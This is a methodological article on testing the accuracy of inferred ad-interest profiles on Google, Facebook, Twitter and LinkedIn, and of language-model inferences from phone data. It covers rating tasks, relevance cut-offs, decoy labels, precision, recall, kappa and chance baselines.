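A single snapshot is particularly bad for measuring recall, because an interest missing at noon may appear by evening. Combining a week's snapshots finds more real interests but also includes mistakes that Google soon corrected. A sensible compromise is to take several snapshots around the time of the survey and calculate precision and recall twice, once for labels that appeared in any snapshot and once for those that appeared in most.

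### Missing sensitive interests

Reitinger and colleagues also used a machine-learning model to infer interests from the pages participants visited, and compared the results with Google's list. They counted subjects such as health conditions, religion and dating as sensitive. On average, 3% of the interests Google listed for a participant were sensitive, compared with 9% of those the model inferred. Among all the different interests found across participants, the figures were 3% and 12%.

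Google probably didn't lack the data to infer sensitive interests, since it had trackers on sites in all 58 sensitive categories. It may have chosen not to infer them, or it may have inferred them and left them off the dashboard. We can't tell which from the study, but the difference matters for a test. If Google doesn't infer an interest in diabetes, the profile lacks it and recall should fall. If Google infers the interest but hides the label, the profile may be right and the tester's copy is incomplete.

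Earlier experiments summarised by Farke and Golla provide some evidence that dashboards omit inferred interests. Datta and colleagues found that visiting certain websites could change a person's ads without changing the interests Google listed. Wills and Tatar also saw ads on subjects missing from the list. But both results could occur even if the list were complete, because an advertiser can target people who have visited its website, whatever their interests are.

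The gap is also smaller in counts than in percentages. Participants had an average of 216 interests on the dashboard, of which roughly six or seven were sensitive, and 110 from browsing, of which roughly ten were. The researchers' model was correct about 71% of the time, so some of those ten were probably mistakes. The evidence for filtering is still reasonable, but it doesn't show that Google removes most sensitive interests.

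### When visible labels don't choose the ad

Even a complete dashboard would omit much of what determines which ads people see, because automated targeting and numerical embeddings can work without readable labels. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested whether changing a visible topic changed the ads. The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users and randomly chose some to tell Facebook they wanted fewer ads about parenting or body weight control. This did not significantly reduce the number of ads on those topics. The researchers suspect that Meta designed its controls for ads that advertisers target by category, and that the controls have not kept up with automated targeting.

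Only 74 people in their experiment used the control, so it could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no relevant ads to visit parenting or weight-loss sites, and those visits may have attracted more such ads.

The platforms' explanations of individual ads only partly reveal the inferred profile. When Caravaca and colleagues compared them, Facebook's listed all the interests an advertiser had selected, Twitter's gave only one, and LinkedIn's gave one reason of each type, such as one skill and one interest. Google's could attribute an ad to estimated interests without listing any. If the advertiser leaves the choice of audience to the platform, there may be no selected interest to report. Castleman and Korolova found that most explanations for obviously local ads did not mention location.

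The interests advertisers can choose also change. Meta combined some options and warned that ads using the unavailable ones would stop running from 15 January 2026, according to a notice quoted in The Keyword's *Meta to remove detailed targeting options in Ads Manager*. A label collected in 2025 may therefore no longer match any option an advertiser can select.

### Profiles without readable labels

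In July 2026, Meta described Hierarchical Interest Representation, a method that learns groups of interests from data instead of starting with a list of named subjects. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Build a graph.** Users, ads, advertisers and products are points in a network. An action, such as a user clicking an ad, creates a link between two points. The link records the type of action and when it happened, and loses weight as it ages.
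2. **Add descriptions.** AI models process text, images and video about advertisers and products. This gives the system some idea of what a new product is before many people have responded to it.
3. **Learn clusters.** During training, a "teacher" sees a wide area of the network around a point, while a "student" sees a narrow one. The student learns to put the point in the same cluster as the teacher does. The system also learns to predict whether two points, such as a user and an ad, have a particular kind of interaction at a given time. The resulting clusters range from broad to narrow.
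4. **Produce embeddings.** Users, ads and clusters all receive positions in the same mathematical space, so the system can measure how close a user is to a cluster or a product.
5. **Convert them into tokens.** The system turns each embedding into a small set of discrete codes, which Meta calls Bag-of-Meaning tokens. A user's tokens represent their interests, and an ad's tokens represent the interests it serves. Finding suitable ads then becomes a quick search for shared tokens.

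A keen cyclist might share a token with advertisers of bicycle lights and energy bars, even though nobody had ever named that token "cycling".

Meta calls the method a "research area" with the potential to improve its ad system, and does not say that it already uses the tokens to choose people's ads. It says it wants to find people with a "genuine, latent interest" in what businesses offer, but it trains the system on engagement and reports no comparison with what people say they want. If someone's clicks overstate their interest in gossip, for example, the tokens could easily overstate it too.

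A researcher inside Meta could still test such a profile by finding the products closest to one of a user's tokens and showing the user six of them alongside six from another participant's token, without saying which were which. If tokens contained no information about individuals, people would prefer their own set about half the time. Researchers outside the company can't see the tokens, but they can ask people how useful their ads are, or change the behaviour of a test account and see whether its ads change. A poor result from these outside tests would be harder to interpret, because the profile might be accurate even if budgets or rival bids kept the best ads from appearing.

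### What to record

Whichever source they use, testers should save the original screenshot or file and note the following:

- **Time:** when they made each copy and when the participant answered the survey. For an export, they need both the date of the request and the date the data arrived.
- **Account:** the platform, the country, any linked accounts, whether other people use the account and whether it has an ad-free subscription.
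- **Settings:** whether personalisation is on, which activity the platform may use for ads, and which labels or topics the participant has changed.
- **Full label path:** every level, such as "Arts & Entertainment → Music & Audio → Classical Music", because "Classical Music" alone loses the broader categories, which tend to last longer. The type of label matters too, so that self-reported facts don't count as inferences.
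- **Stated reason:** the platform's exact explanation for the label or ad. If it gives none, the tester should leave this blank and not guess from the person's browsing.

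## Asking users to rate their inferred interests

The simplest way to check a profile is to show people their inferred interests and ask whether each one fits. The share they accept is the profile's precision, measured against the interests they declare. These ratings can't measure recall, because people don't see the interests the platform missed.

### Setting up the task

Most profiles are too long to rate in full. The median participant in Caravaca and colleagues' study had 543 labels across four platforms, and one had 2,146. Software should therefore pick a random sample of labels for each participant to rate. If participants choose the labels themselves, they may skip the ones that puzzle or embarrass them, and if they start at the top of the list, the result depends on how the platform sorts it.

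The sampling rule also determines how much each platform counts towards the result. Bashir and colleagues gave each participant 20 labels, drawn in proportion to the length of the person's lists, but no more than 12 from any one dashboard. Without this limit, Facebook would have supplied about 18 of the 20 for someone with lists of average length. Drawing the same number of labels from each platform is better for comparing them.

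Twenty labels per person are enough for a group average but not for judging one person's profile. If 40% of someone's labels are correct, about half of random samples of 20 will contain six or fewer correct labels, or ten or more. Caravaca and colleagues asked each participant for at least 200 ratings. The median participant gave 276, and more than a quarter rated every label they had.

The extension first showed labels used in ads the person had received, then showed the rest in random order. People tend to rate the labels from their ads more highly, so the ratings of anyone who stopped early were skewed slightly upward. The effect was probably small, because the extension collected only 1,477 such ads, compared with 45,310 ratings.

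Participants should not know which platform assigned a label, since someone who dislikes Facebook may rate its labels lower. Caravaca and colleagues hid the source and mixed the platforms' labels together. If several platforms had assigned the same label, the participant rated it only once.

What people are judging depends on how the question is worded. Bashir and colleagues asked "Are you interested in X?" and deliberately didn't mention ads or buying. Caravaca and colleagues asked how relevant each label was, from one star for irrelevant to five for very relevant. Roof repairs are relevant to someone with a leaking roof, but that person may not be interested in them. "Is this label accurate?" is less clear than either question, since people may answer yes just because they remember looking the subject up.

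Both studies used five-point scales, which separate a mild interest from a strong one. If the midpoint has no description, one person may choose 3 for a mild interest and another because they don't understand the label. Facebook's labels in Bashir and colleagues' study included "Lensbaby" and "Laser lighting display", so a separate "I don't understand this label" button would be useful.

People who rate hundreds of labels for money may stop reading them. To catch this, Caravaca and colleagues added about five fake labels for every 200 real ones, without telling participants. The fake labels were random strings such as "Dmxpchtn qm 14", which nobody could sincerely find relevant. The researchers accepted a person's work only if that person gave the fake labels an average of two stars or fewer, which allowed for a few slips.

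With five fake labels, someone who clicked at random would have about an 8% chance of passing. But someone who gave every label one star would always pass, and would make the platforms look worse than they are. Researchers can catch this by checking for people who give nearly every label the same rating. Repeating a few real labels later in the task would also show whether people answer consistently.

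The extension also checked speed. If a participant's last 12 ratings averaged less than 590 milliseconds apart, it blocked the page for a few seconds, and for longer if the participant rushed again. The researchers set this lenient limit after timing themselves rating labels properly. A person could still get through 200 labels in just under two minutes, so the check stops people who barely look at the labels but not people who read each one and hardly think about it.

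Participants sped up over roughly the first 30% of their labels and then kept a fairly steady pace. Caravaca and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not tire, but the evidence is weak because bored people can also click steadily.

Finally, researchers should decide which ratings will count as "relevant" before they see any of them. Otherwise they can choose the cut-off that gives the result they hoped for.

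### How many labels people accept

Bashir and colleagues recruited 220 people in early 2018 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. Eighty-two were undergraduates at a university in Pakistan, who received food coupons worth about $2. The other 138 lived in the United States. They joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and were paid $4 or $5.

The researchers' extension collected labels from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and Nielsen's eXelate. The average profile contained 524 interests on Facebook, 422 on BlueKai, 42 on Google and 9 on eXelate. The extension also collected the names of advertisers whose websites or apps, according to Facebook, the person had used. The researchers treated these names as interests. Participants rated labels only from Google, Facebook and eXelate, because BlueKai displayed its labels as images, which the extension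 could not turn into survey questions on the spot.

For each label, participants rated their interest on a scale from "not at all" to "very", then answered the questions about related ads.

Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the labels. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as relevant, between 86% and 91% of participants, depending on the country, found fewer than half of their labels relevant. When they also counted ratings of 3, that share fell to between 52% and 56%. None of the three companies did noticeably better than the others.

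The two groups gave similar ratings even though they differed in age, country and how they joined the study, so the low figure is less likely to have come from one unusual group. However, both groups were younger and better educated than web users in general.

Editing a profile didn't seem to help much. About 17% of the American participants said they had edited their Google or Facebook interests, yet they rated their labels much as the Pakistani participants did, none of whom reported any editing. Those who reported editing may have changed only a few labels, or exaggerated how much they changed. The platforms may also have added new mistakes afterwards.

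The ads that participants remembered matched their interests better than the labels did, and 49% of those ads were about subjects they had rated 4 or 5. People may remember ads better when they like the subject, so this is poor evidence that the platforms chose ads well.

Bashir and colleagues also checked whether different companies inferred the same interests for the same person. They couldn't compare the labels directly, because one company might list "Tennis" and another "Wimbledon". So three people sorted all 68,000 or so labels into 465 categories from the Open Directory Project, a web directory compiled by volunteers, and voted when they disagreed.

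For most pairs of companies, one company's profile of the median person contained at most 25% of the categories in the other's. Facebook was the exception, with 59% to 76% of the categories in the other companies' profiles, but its lists were so long that some overlap was inevitable. Two profiles with little overlap can both be accurate, since Google may have detected someone's interest in cricket and eXelate their interest in cooking. But in that case, each company has missed a real interest that the other found.

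Caravaca and colleagues collected about ten times as many ratings from fewer people. Their 154 participants, also from Prolific, were aged 18 to 55, and about 65% were men. All of them had a Google account, ad personalisation switched on and an account on at least two of Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn.

| Platform | Median number of labels | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
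| Facebook | 317 | 29.5% | 14.9% | 17.0% | 38.6% |
| Google | 43 | 23.6% | 15.9% | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 21.1% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% | 36.7% |

Caravaca and colleagues argue that users should give four or five stars to most of a good platform's labels. None of the four platforms reached 50%, and a simple list of topics from people's browsing history did better than all of them. Twitter had the most one-star labels, perhaps because it attaches keywords to people after they interact with a single post.

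The percentages in the table pool all the ratings, so people who rated more labels count for more. The researchers also calculated each person's average rating for each platform, leaving out anyone who had rated fewer than ten of that platform's labels. The average was at least four stars for 23% of people on LinkedIn, 12% on Google, 10% on Facebook and 9% on Twitter. LinkedIn comes first by either method, but even there most people's average was below four stars.

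Participants' ratings were at least related to their online behaviour. Caravaca and colleagues could also derive 188 of the labels on the platforms' lists from the person's browsing history, and people rated these much more highly than the rest. The researchers conclude that biased self-reports did not distort their results. That goes a little too far, because someone can answer honestly about most subjects and still falsely deny an interest in celebrity gossip.

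On Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, people who rated more labels found a larger share of them irrelevant, giving them one or two stars. This may be because a platform starts with interests it has strong evidence for and then adds weaker guesses. But people who do many different things online may also be harder to profile, and anyone with a shared account will collect other people's interests. Comparing different people can't separate these explanations. A better test would check whether each person gave the lowest ratings to the labels the platform was least confident about.

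### Where the cut-off falls

The Facebook ratings show how much depends on the definition of "relevant":

- With a cut-off of four stars, 38.6% of labels are relevant.
- With a cut-off of three stars, the figure is 38.6% + 17.0% = 55.6%.
- With a cut-off of two stars, it is 55.6% + 14.9% = 70.5%.

One article could report that Facebook is wrong about 61% of people's interests and another could report 30%, even if both used the same ratings.

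The platforms rank in the same order at all three cut-offs, with LinkedIn first and Twitter last. But the gap between those two grows from about 5 percentage points at four stars to 15 at two stars, mainly because Twitter has so many one-star labels. Caravaca and colleagues' conclusion that no platform gets most labels right also depends on their cut-off. If we count three stars as relevant, all four platforms get most labels right, at between 51.6% and 62.1%.

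There is a good argument for the stricter cut-off if an advertiser is paying to reach people who care about a subject, since someone who gives "cruises" three stars probably isn't about to book one. The lenient cut-off may be fairer to the platform when judging legal accuracy, because even a slight interest in cruises is an interest, and only users who give one star have clearly rejected the label.

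This helps explain why headline figures vary so much. Bashir and colleagues' figure is 27%, while a study of Facebook by Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022) found about 29% of labels wrong, which implies that about 71% were right. In the study that used star ratings, moving the cut-off from four stars to two changes the Facebook figure by 32 percentage points without changing any ratings, so different definitions could account for most of the 44-point gap. The share of labels given one star in that study, 29.5%, is close to Sabir and colleagues' 29%, but that may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different methods.

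The cut-off can't explain the rest of the difference, because Bashir and colleagues seem to have counted ratings of 4 and 5 as strong interest, the same range that gives 38.6% for Facebook in the later study. Their lower figure could reflect the wording of the question, the participants, the advertisers they included as interests, or changes in the platforms since 2018. Nobody has put one study's questions to the other's participants, so we can't tell how much each of these matters.

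Some accuracy figures are percentages of users rather than of interests. Farke and Golla showed 133 Google users their own lists of interests and asked how accurate each list was as a whole. Sixty-five chose "moderately" or "extremely" accurate, 50 chose "somewhat", 15 "slightly" and three "not at all". So 86% of users found their list at least somewhat accurate. This doesn't mean that 86% of the interests were right, because someone could reasonably choose "somewhat accurate" for a list that was half wrong.

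For these reasons, a study should publish the share of labels that received each rating as well as its headline figure, so that readers who prefer a different cut-off can recalculate the figure.

### Labels that fit almost anyone

In Bashir and colleagues' study, the ten most common Facebook interests included "Food", "Music", "Technology" and "Facebook". Nearly everyone can agree that they are interested in food, so a platform could improve its ratings by giving everybody that label and learning nothing about them. (Also in the top ten was Entre Ríos, a province of Argentina, which is a strange thing for people in Pakistan and the United States to have in common.)

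Caravaca and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to labels with larger audiences. On Twitter, the median audience for labels rated one or two stars was 10 to 100 times smaller than for those rated four or five. Facebook showed a similar pattern. On LinkedIn, where nearly all labels have large audiences, the difference was slight.

The researchers recommend that platforms keep popular interests and drop niche ones, partly because rare interests make people easier to identify. This would probably raise precision and protect privacy, but it could also make profiles less useful, since a maker of fishing rods gains little from knowing that someone likes "Sports". The higher ratings for popular interests may show that platforms are better at detecting them, or only that they are easier to guess.

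Farke and Golla's study shows how differently users and platforms describe the same activity. Before seeing Google's list, participants looked at up to nine of their past searches, YouTube videos and map activities, and wrote down the interests they thought Google would infer from them. Many of the labels they wrote were very specific, such as "Minecraft" or "Taylor Swift Red". Participants with ad personalisation switched on wrote 2,615 labels, of which only 700 appeared on their Google lists.

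Participants then had to look at their real list for at least 30 seconds before continuing. The median list had 180 interests, so someone with a list that long who continued after 30 seconds had about a sixth of a second for each. Participants' ratings of the whole list were probably quick impressions, in which a few dozen broad but correct labels can easily outweigh some odd ones.

When participants explained their ratings, 54 mentioned mistakes. Some said that Google had inferred an interest from a single search or from searches they had made for someone else. One said they had never looked up anime or bread makers, and another said all the interests were out of date.

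Even so, people became significantly less concerned about Google's data collection after seeing their labels. Some said this was because the labels contained mistakes, while others said the labels were too general to reveal anything personal. Farke and Golla call the second reaction the "generic paradox". A label such as "Apparel" fits millions of people and seems harmless, but 180 such labels together can describe one person quite precisely.

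A profile made up entirely of broad labels can still be informative if the combination is unusual. An accuracy test that rates each label separately will miss this, so researchers could also show each participant two complete profiles and ask which one is theirs.

For single labels, it helps to ask a follow-up question. Users who accept "Sports" can be asked which sport they had in mind and whether they would want to see ads about it. If most people name the sport they follow and want the ads, the label is broad but useful. If many reply that everybody likes some sport, its high rating means very little. The value of a high rating depends on how many people would accept the label, which may have little to do with how broad it sounds. "Cricket", for example, will fit far more students in Pakistan than in the United States.

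### Inferences written by a language model

Language models can now write a profile in full sentences. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, asked people to rate such sentences. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through Prolific and paid them $15 each. Participants installed an app called Priva-See, which worked as follows:

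1. The app asked for access to the person's photos, contacts, calendar and location, as well as reminders on iPhones. It uploaded ten photos, the current location and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders.
2. Two of Meta's Llama models looked for conclusions about sensitive subjects such as health, politics and relationships. One read the text and the other examined the photos.
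3. A further step chose five inferences that seemed likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.
4. The participant rated the accuracy of each one, and only afterwards saw the model's reasons for it. This order matters because a persuasive explanation might have changed the rating.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and 16.7% somewhat accurate. They called 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The cut-off matters here too, because counting "somewhat accurate" as correct raises the share of correct inferences from 48.8% to 65.5%.

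The scale was slightly lopsided, running from "Extremely Inaccurate" to just "Accurate". People may be more willing to choose a plain word than an extreme one, so this wording could have put more inferences in the top group and fewer in the bottom one.

We also can't compare these percentages directly with the ratings of ad labels, because participants judged whether a statement was true, not whether they were interested in a subject. About a quarter of the inferences concerned places, 18% activities, 17% money and 9% interests. The system had also picked its five best guesses for each person. A test of a full profile would have to include the weaker guesses, so accuracy would probably be lower.

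Radway and colleagues see their results as a lower bound on what companies could do, because companies have more data, more computing power and models built for the purpose. Newer models would probably do better. But the results aren't a lower bound for the profiles that ad platforms hold today, because a platform may not have access to a user's calendar and can't limit itself to five guesses about each user.

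The wording of a full sentence can make an inference easier to accept, a problem that short labels mostly avoid. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them". For example, one participant saw the inference that they or someone close to them had a child with special needs. Many people could agree with that, since it covers their whole family and perhaps their friends.

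Other sentences combined several claims. One described the participant as a homeowner in a suburban area with a moderate to high income, "likely with dependents". A participant who owns a suburban home but has a low income and no children could reasonably choose any of the middle three answers. Rating the four claims separately would show which ones the model got right.

At the other extreme, some inferences were so specific that they could fit only one person. The system gave one participant their car insurance policy number, which it had read from a photo. This was accurate, but copying a fact doesn't show that the system can work out what a person is like. An accuracy score should therefore count copied facts separately from real inferences.

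Of the wrong inferences that participants explained, a third were assumptions about income, 19% concerned dates or timing, and 12% were true of somebody else. In one case, a photo showed a participant's daughter with a horse, and the model inferred that the participant had a connection to the horse. Assumptions about income might cause fewer errors in another sample, since 29% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with about 8% of Americans.

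People were generally more comfortable with accurate inferences, reporting that they were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some people, however, liked flattering mistakes. One participant whose income the model had overestimated was happy for others to believe the overestimate. Researchers should ask about comfort separately, so that people don't use the accuracy question to say whether they like the description.

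About half of the eligible people whom Radway and colleagues recruited did not accept or consent to the study. Those who took part expressed about as much concern for privacy as participants in earlier research, but they may still have differed from the others in what was on their phones, since someone with a very revealing calendar has a good reason to refuse.

### Adding another person's inferences as decoys

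Random strings only reveal which users aren't reading the labels. Researchers can also mix in decoys, which are real inferences about a different person, to identify users who read carefully but agree with anything plausible, and labels that would fit almost anyone.

Suppose participants accept 60% of their own labels. If they accept 20% of the decoys, the platform has clearly inferred something about them as individuals. If they accept 55%, most of the apparent accuracy comes from labels that fit many people or from participants who tend to accept any label. Radway and colleagues describe no decoys, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth for their 48.8%. As a decoy, the insurance policy number would have been wrong for everyone else, but the description of the suburban homeowner would have fitted many other participants.

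A decoy test needs some care:

1. Pair people who use the same platform and live in the same country. Pairing people of similar age and the same gender makes the test harder, because the profile then has to contain more than the typical interests of, say, women in their thirties.
2. Treat shared labels evenly. If both people have "Music", it can't serve as a decoy for either of them. Removing it only from the decoys would leave an easy label among the real ones and make the platform look better than it is. The researcher should remove it from both sets, or count it in both.
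3. Show equal numbers of real labels and decoys in random order, with the same style and level of detail.
4. Tell participants that some labels may belong to someone else, but not which ones. This is more honest than implying that every label is theirs, and it makes it easier to say no.
5. Compare the share of real labels that people accept with the share of decoys, using the same cut-off for both.

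AI-written inferences make good decoys because people are most likely to accept fluent, cautious sentences by mistake. But many mention a town, an employer or a relative's name, which makes them easy to rule out. A participant in Ohio will reject a sentence about living in Texas, so a test full of such decoys would make the system look impressive just for knowing which state people live in. The researcher can choose decoys from the same area or report inferences about places separately.

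Using decoys also means showing one participant's private information to another. A label such as "Cooking" carries little risk, but one inference in Radway and colleagues' study named a participant's ADHD medication. For each inference, their app let participants choose whether to give the researchers the original text, a summary in their own words or nothing. A decoy study would need separate permission to show the text to other participants, and it should leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. If people mostly withhold their most specific inferences, the remaining decoys will be vaguer than the real inferences and easier to accept. The researcher should then compare the decoys only with real inferences that participants were also willing to share.

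## Finding missed interests and allowing for chance

Ratings can help a platform remove mistakes, but not find the interests it missed. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender system that shows users their interests in plain language, and reports why users rejected some of them. In 41% of rejections, they had viewed something without being interested in it, in 29% the interest had been temporary, and in 21% they had no interest in the subject.

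Conference notes on snurb.info (2018) describe a study in which Facebook users answered a survey and donated their data. Facebook listed no political interests for 52% of them, and only one or two for another 26%. Asking participants to rate their political labels would have left about half with nothing to rate, including any who follow politics closely. The published study, *Algorithmic inference, political interest, and exposure to news and politics on Facebook* (Thorson, Cotter and colleagues, 2021), combined the labels with survey answers, and a test of recall needs both.

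### Asking before showing the profile

To find missed interests, researchers can ask every participant about the same fixed list of subjects before anyone sees a profile. With a fixed list, people don't have to remember all their interests unprompted, and their answers show which subjects don't interest them as well as which do. The questions come first because someone who has just seen "cruises" among their labels may wonder whether they want one.

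For each subject, participants then fall into four groups:

| | Interested | Not interested |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged (has the label) | a | b |
| Not tagged | c | d |

Precision is a ÷ (a + b) and recall is a ÷ (a + c), where a is the number of listed interests that the user really has, b is the number of listed interests they don't have, and c is the number of their interests missing from the list. Asking users to rate only the platform's own list gives a and b but not c, so it can't measure recall.

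The list of interests should not come entirely from the platform's own labels, because it would leave out interests the platform has no label for. Researchers also need to decide in advance which labels count towards each subject, and to ask users about the same thing the label describes.

Ali (2018), in *Measuring Bias in Facebook's Ad-Targeting Attributes*, shows why a survey's wording matters. He asked 300 Americans about ten lines of work and several financial subjects, then compared their answers with the share of American users to whom Facebook gave each label. Facebook's figures were much higher for sales and design, and much lower for financial subjects such as insurance and credit cards. But the survey asked whether people were interested in pursuing a job in each field. Someone who likes looking at well-designed kitchens could reasonably have Facebook's "Design" label without wanting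 to become a designer.

Ali also had only group totals for Facebook. If 400 people out of 1,000 are interested in gambling and 400 have the gambling label, the two groups may overlap completely or not at all. To fill in the table, a researcher needs each person's survey answer and label.

### Musical taste in Hungary

Kmetty and Németh (2020), in *How to measure musical preference on Facebook*, collected both. Between April and September 2019, a market research company invited 150 Facebook users from eastern Hungary to its office. Three-quarters were women and 63% were aged 18 to 28, so they were not typical of Hungarians. They filled in a questionnaire and shared parts of their Facebook archives, after an interviewer had run a script that replaced people's names with codes. The researchers compared three measures:

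- **Survey ratings.** Participants rated nine genres from 1 (absolutely do not like) to 7 (really like).
- **Page likes.** Participants had liked 52,701 pages, of which Facebook classed 3,803 as music. Two sociology students sorted the music pages by genre. The researchers counted a genre only if a person had liked at least two of its pages, because the students might have misfiled one.
- **Inferred interests.** The researchers grouped Facebook's ad labels into seven genres, merging hip-hop with rap. They found no label for *mulatós*, a mixture of Roma wedding music and techno.

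The average participant had labels for 3.8 of the seven genres. Five percent had all seven and 7% had none.

| Genre | Rated 5 to 7 | Rated 6 or 7 | Liked two or more pages | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 48% | 32% | 53% | 81% |
| Hip-hop/rap | 43–44% | 21–23% | 43% | 73% |
| Pop | 71% | 42% | 67% | 68% |
| Electronic | 41% | 24% | 47% | 68% |
| Jazz/blues | 28% | 17% | 8% | 32% |
| World music | 50% | 33% | 7% | 30% |
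| Classical | 22% | 12% | 11% | 24% |
| *Mulatós* | 30% | 21% | 10% | No label |

If a rating of 5 or more counts as liking a genre, Facebook over-counted fans of rock, hip-hop/rap and electronic music by 27 to 33 percentage points. It under-counted fans of world music by 20 points, even though that genre had the second-highest average rating, after pop. With a stricter cut-off of 6, Facebook still over-counted fans of rock, hip-hop/rap and electronic music, and also over-counted fans of pop, but its figure for world music was about right.

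How the researchers grouped the labels may explain part of this. They counted five labels as rock, including "Blues music" and "Rhythm and blues music", but only one as pop. A blues fan could therefore count as tagged with rock, even though the survey grouped blues with jazz. But world music had four labels and still came out low, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation.

Kmetty and Németh suggest two other explanations. Facebook uses friends' interests to infer a person's own, and may overestimate how much friends' musical tastes have in common. It may also err towards labelling too many people, because a business can lose more by missing a fan than by including someone who isn't one.

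The researchers were surprised that the survey ratings agreed better with page likes than with the inferred interests, since Facebook can use much more than page likes. Page likes and inferred interests correlated above 0.9. The percentages in the table alone give a correlation of 0.92, so this figure may reflect each genre's popularity in the whole group rather than how well the two measures agreed about each person. For individuals, the correlations between survey ratings and page likes were much weaker. The highest was 0.44, for hip-hop/rap, and for world music it was −0.02.

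A platform can also miss interests because users have liked too few pages to reveal them. About 11% of participants had liked no music pages, yet they strongly liked about as many genres as the others did. They had liked few pages of any kind, an average of 55 compared with 620 for the others. New users present a similar problem. Among 85 people with long histories and at least five music page likes, the first two years of likes revealed 61% of the genres that seven years did. Recall will be low for both groups even if the platform interprets every like correctly.

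The study doesn't give a two-by-two table for each genre, but its totals limit the possible precision and recall. For rock, 81% of participants had the label and 48% rated the genre 5 or more, so between 29% (81 + 48 − 100) and 48% of participants must be in both groups. This puts precision between about 36% and 60%, and recall between about 60% and 100%. For world music, 30% had the label and 50% liked the genre, so recall can't be much above 60% even if every label was correct.

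Facebook had no way to record an interest in *mulatós*, so recall for it is zero. Researchers should report such gaps separately from cases where a label exists but wasn't assigned to the person. Better inference could fix those cases, but recording *mulatós* would require a new label.

### What guessing would achieve

A platform could get recall of 81% for rock without knowing anything about anyone's taste. Suppose half of 1,000 people like rock, and the platform gives the label to 81% of them at random:

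| | Likes rock | Doesn't like rock |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 405 | 405 |
| Not tagged | 95 | 95 |

Recall is 405 ÷ 500 = 81% and precision is 405 ÷ 810 = 50%. If labels are random, expected recall equals the share of people tagged, and expected precision equals the base rate, which is the share of people studied who have the interest. The range of possible recall in the Hungarian rock data includes 81%, so we can't tell from the published totals whether Facebook did better than chance.

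Three other measures help to reveal guessing:

- **Specificity** is the share of people without the interest who don't have the label, d ÷ (b + d). Here it is 95 ÷ 500 = 19%.
- **Lift** is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 50% ÷ 50% = 1, so people with the label are no more likely than anyone else to like rock.
- **Cohen's kappa** measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Here the label and the survey agree about 405 + 95 = 500 people, or 0.5. By chance they would agree about (0.81 × 0.5) + (0.19 × 0.5) = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0, while perfect agreement would give 1.

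Two more hypothetical cases, each with 1,000 people, show how the measures change. In the first, the platform tags the same number of people as interested in rock as before, but chooses them more accurately. In the second, only ten people like fishing.

| | Rock, random | Rock, better | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged and interested | 405 | 450 | 8 |
| Tagged but not interested | 405 | 360 | 12 |
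| Interested but not tagged | 95 | 50 | 2 |
| Neither | 95 | 140 | 978 |
| Precision | 50% | 56% | 40% |
| Recall | 81% | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 19% | 28% | 99% |
| Lift | 1.0 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Specificity is misleading for rare interests. It is 99% for fishing even though 12 of the 20 fishing labels are wrong, and it would be 100% if the platform gave nobody the label.

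Lift can be very high for a rare interest but not for a common one, because its maximum is 1 divided by the base rate. That maximum is 100 for fishing but only 1.1 for an interest that 90% of people share. Lift also doesn't measure how many interests the platform missed. If the platform tagged only one of the ten anglers and nobody else, lift would be 100 but recall would be 10%.

Kappa falls when a platform tags many more people than are interested, even if it misses nobody. If all 500 rock fans had the label along with 310 other people, kappa would be only 0.38, though an advertiser who wants to reach every fan might be happy with that result. Kappa also varies with the base rate. A label with 80% recall and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.70 if half of people have the interest, but 0.39 if only 5% do. It is therefore risky to conclude from kappa alone that a platform detects one interest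 better than another. Researchers should publish all four counts for each interest so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

### Building a chance baseline

A chance baseline is the agreement we would expect if profiles contained no information about the person they describe. Kappa includes this baseline for a single interest. For whole profiles, researchers can estimate it by comparing each person's survey answers with someone else's labels. Because everyone has answered the same questions, a computer can do this without showing participants each other's labels, which avoids the main privacy problem with decoys.

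Swapping keeps the length of each profile and the popularity of each label the same. The researcher shuffles the profiles at random, recalculates precision and recall, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The average is the baseline, and the spread shows how much the results vary by chance. With 150 people, of whom half like rock and 81% have the label, about 95% of shuffles would give recall between 75% and 88%. An actual recall of 85% would be weak evidence that the labels work.

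Luck matters even more in small studies. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 participants chose between a profile of themselves and its opposite. Fourteen (61%) chose correctly, but if all 23 had guessed, a result at least that far from half would occur about 40% of the time.

As with decoys, swaps between similar people make a harder test. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a language model users' histories to help it categorise news articles. The model was more accurate with a user's own history than with a random user's, but category labels alone reproduced 86% of that difference. For people who were not in the training data, accuracy was only 0.65 percentage points higher with their own history than with a similar user's, and the evidence for any advantage was inconclusive.

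Researchers can therefore use several increasingly strict swaps, first with anyone, then with someone of the same age and gender, and finally with someone who has similar broad interests. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a comparable series of controls for language models and notes that some records have no close match, so the strictest comparison leaves them out. For ad profiles, the people left out would probably be those with the most unusual interests.

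Another baseline is to give everybody the same popular labels. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) compared personal recommendations for privacy settings with a fixed page of the settings most people had chosen, and users preferred the personal recommendations.

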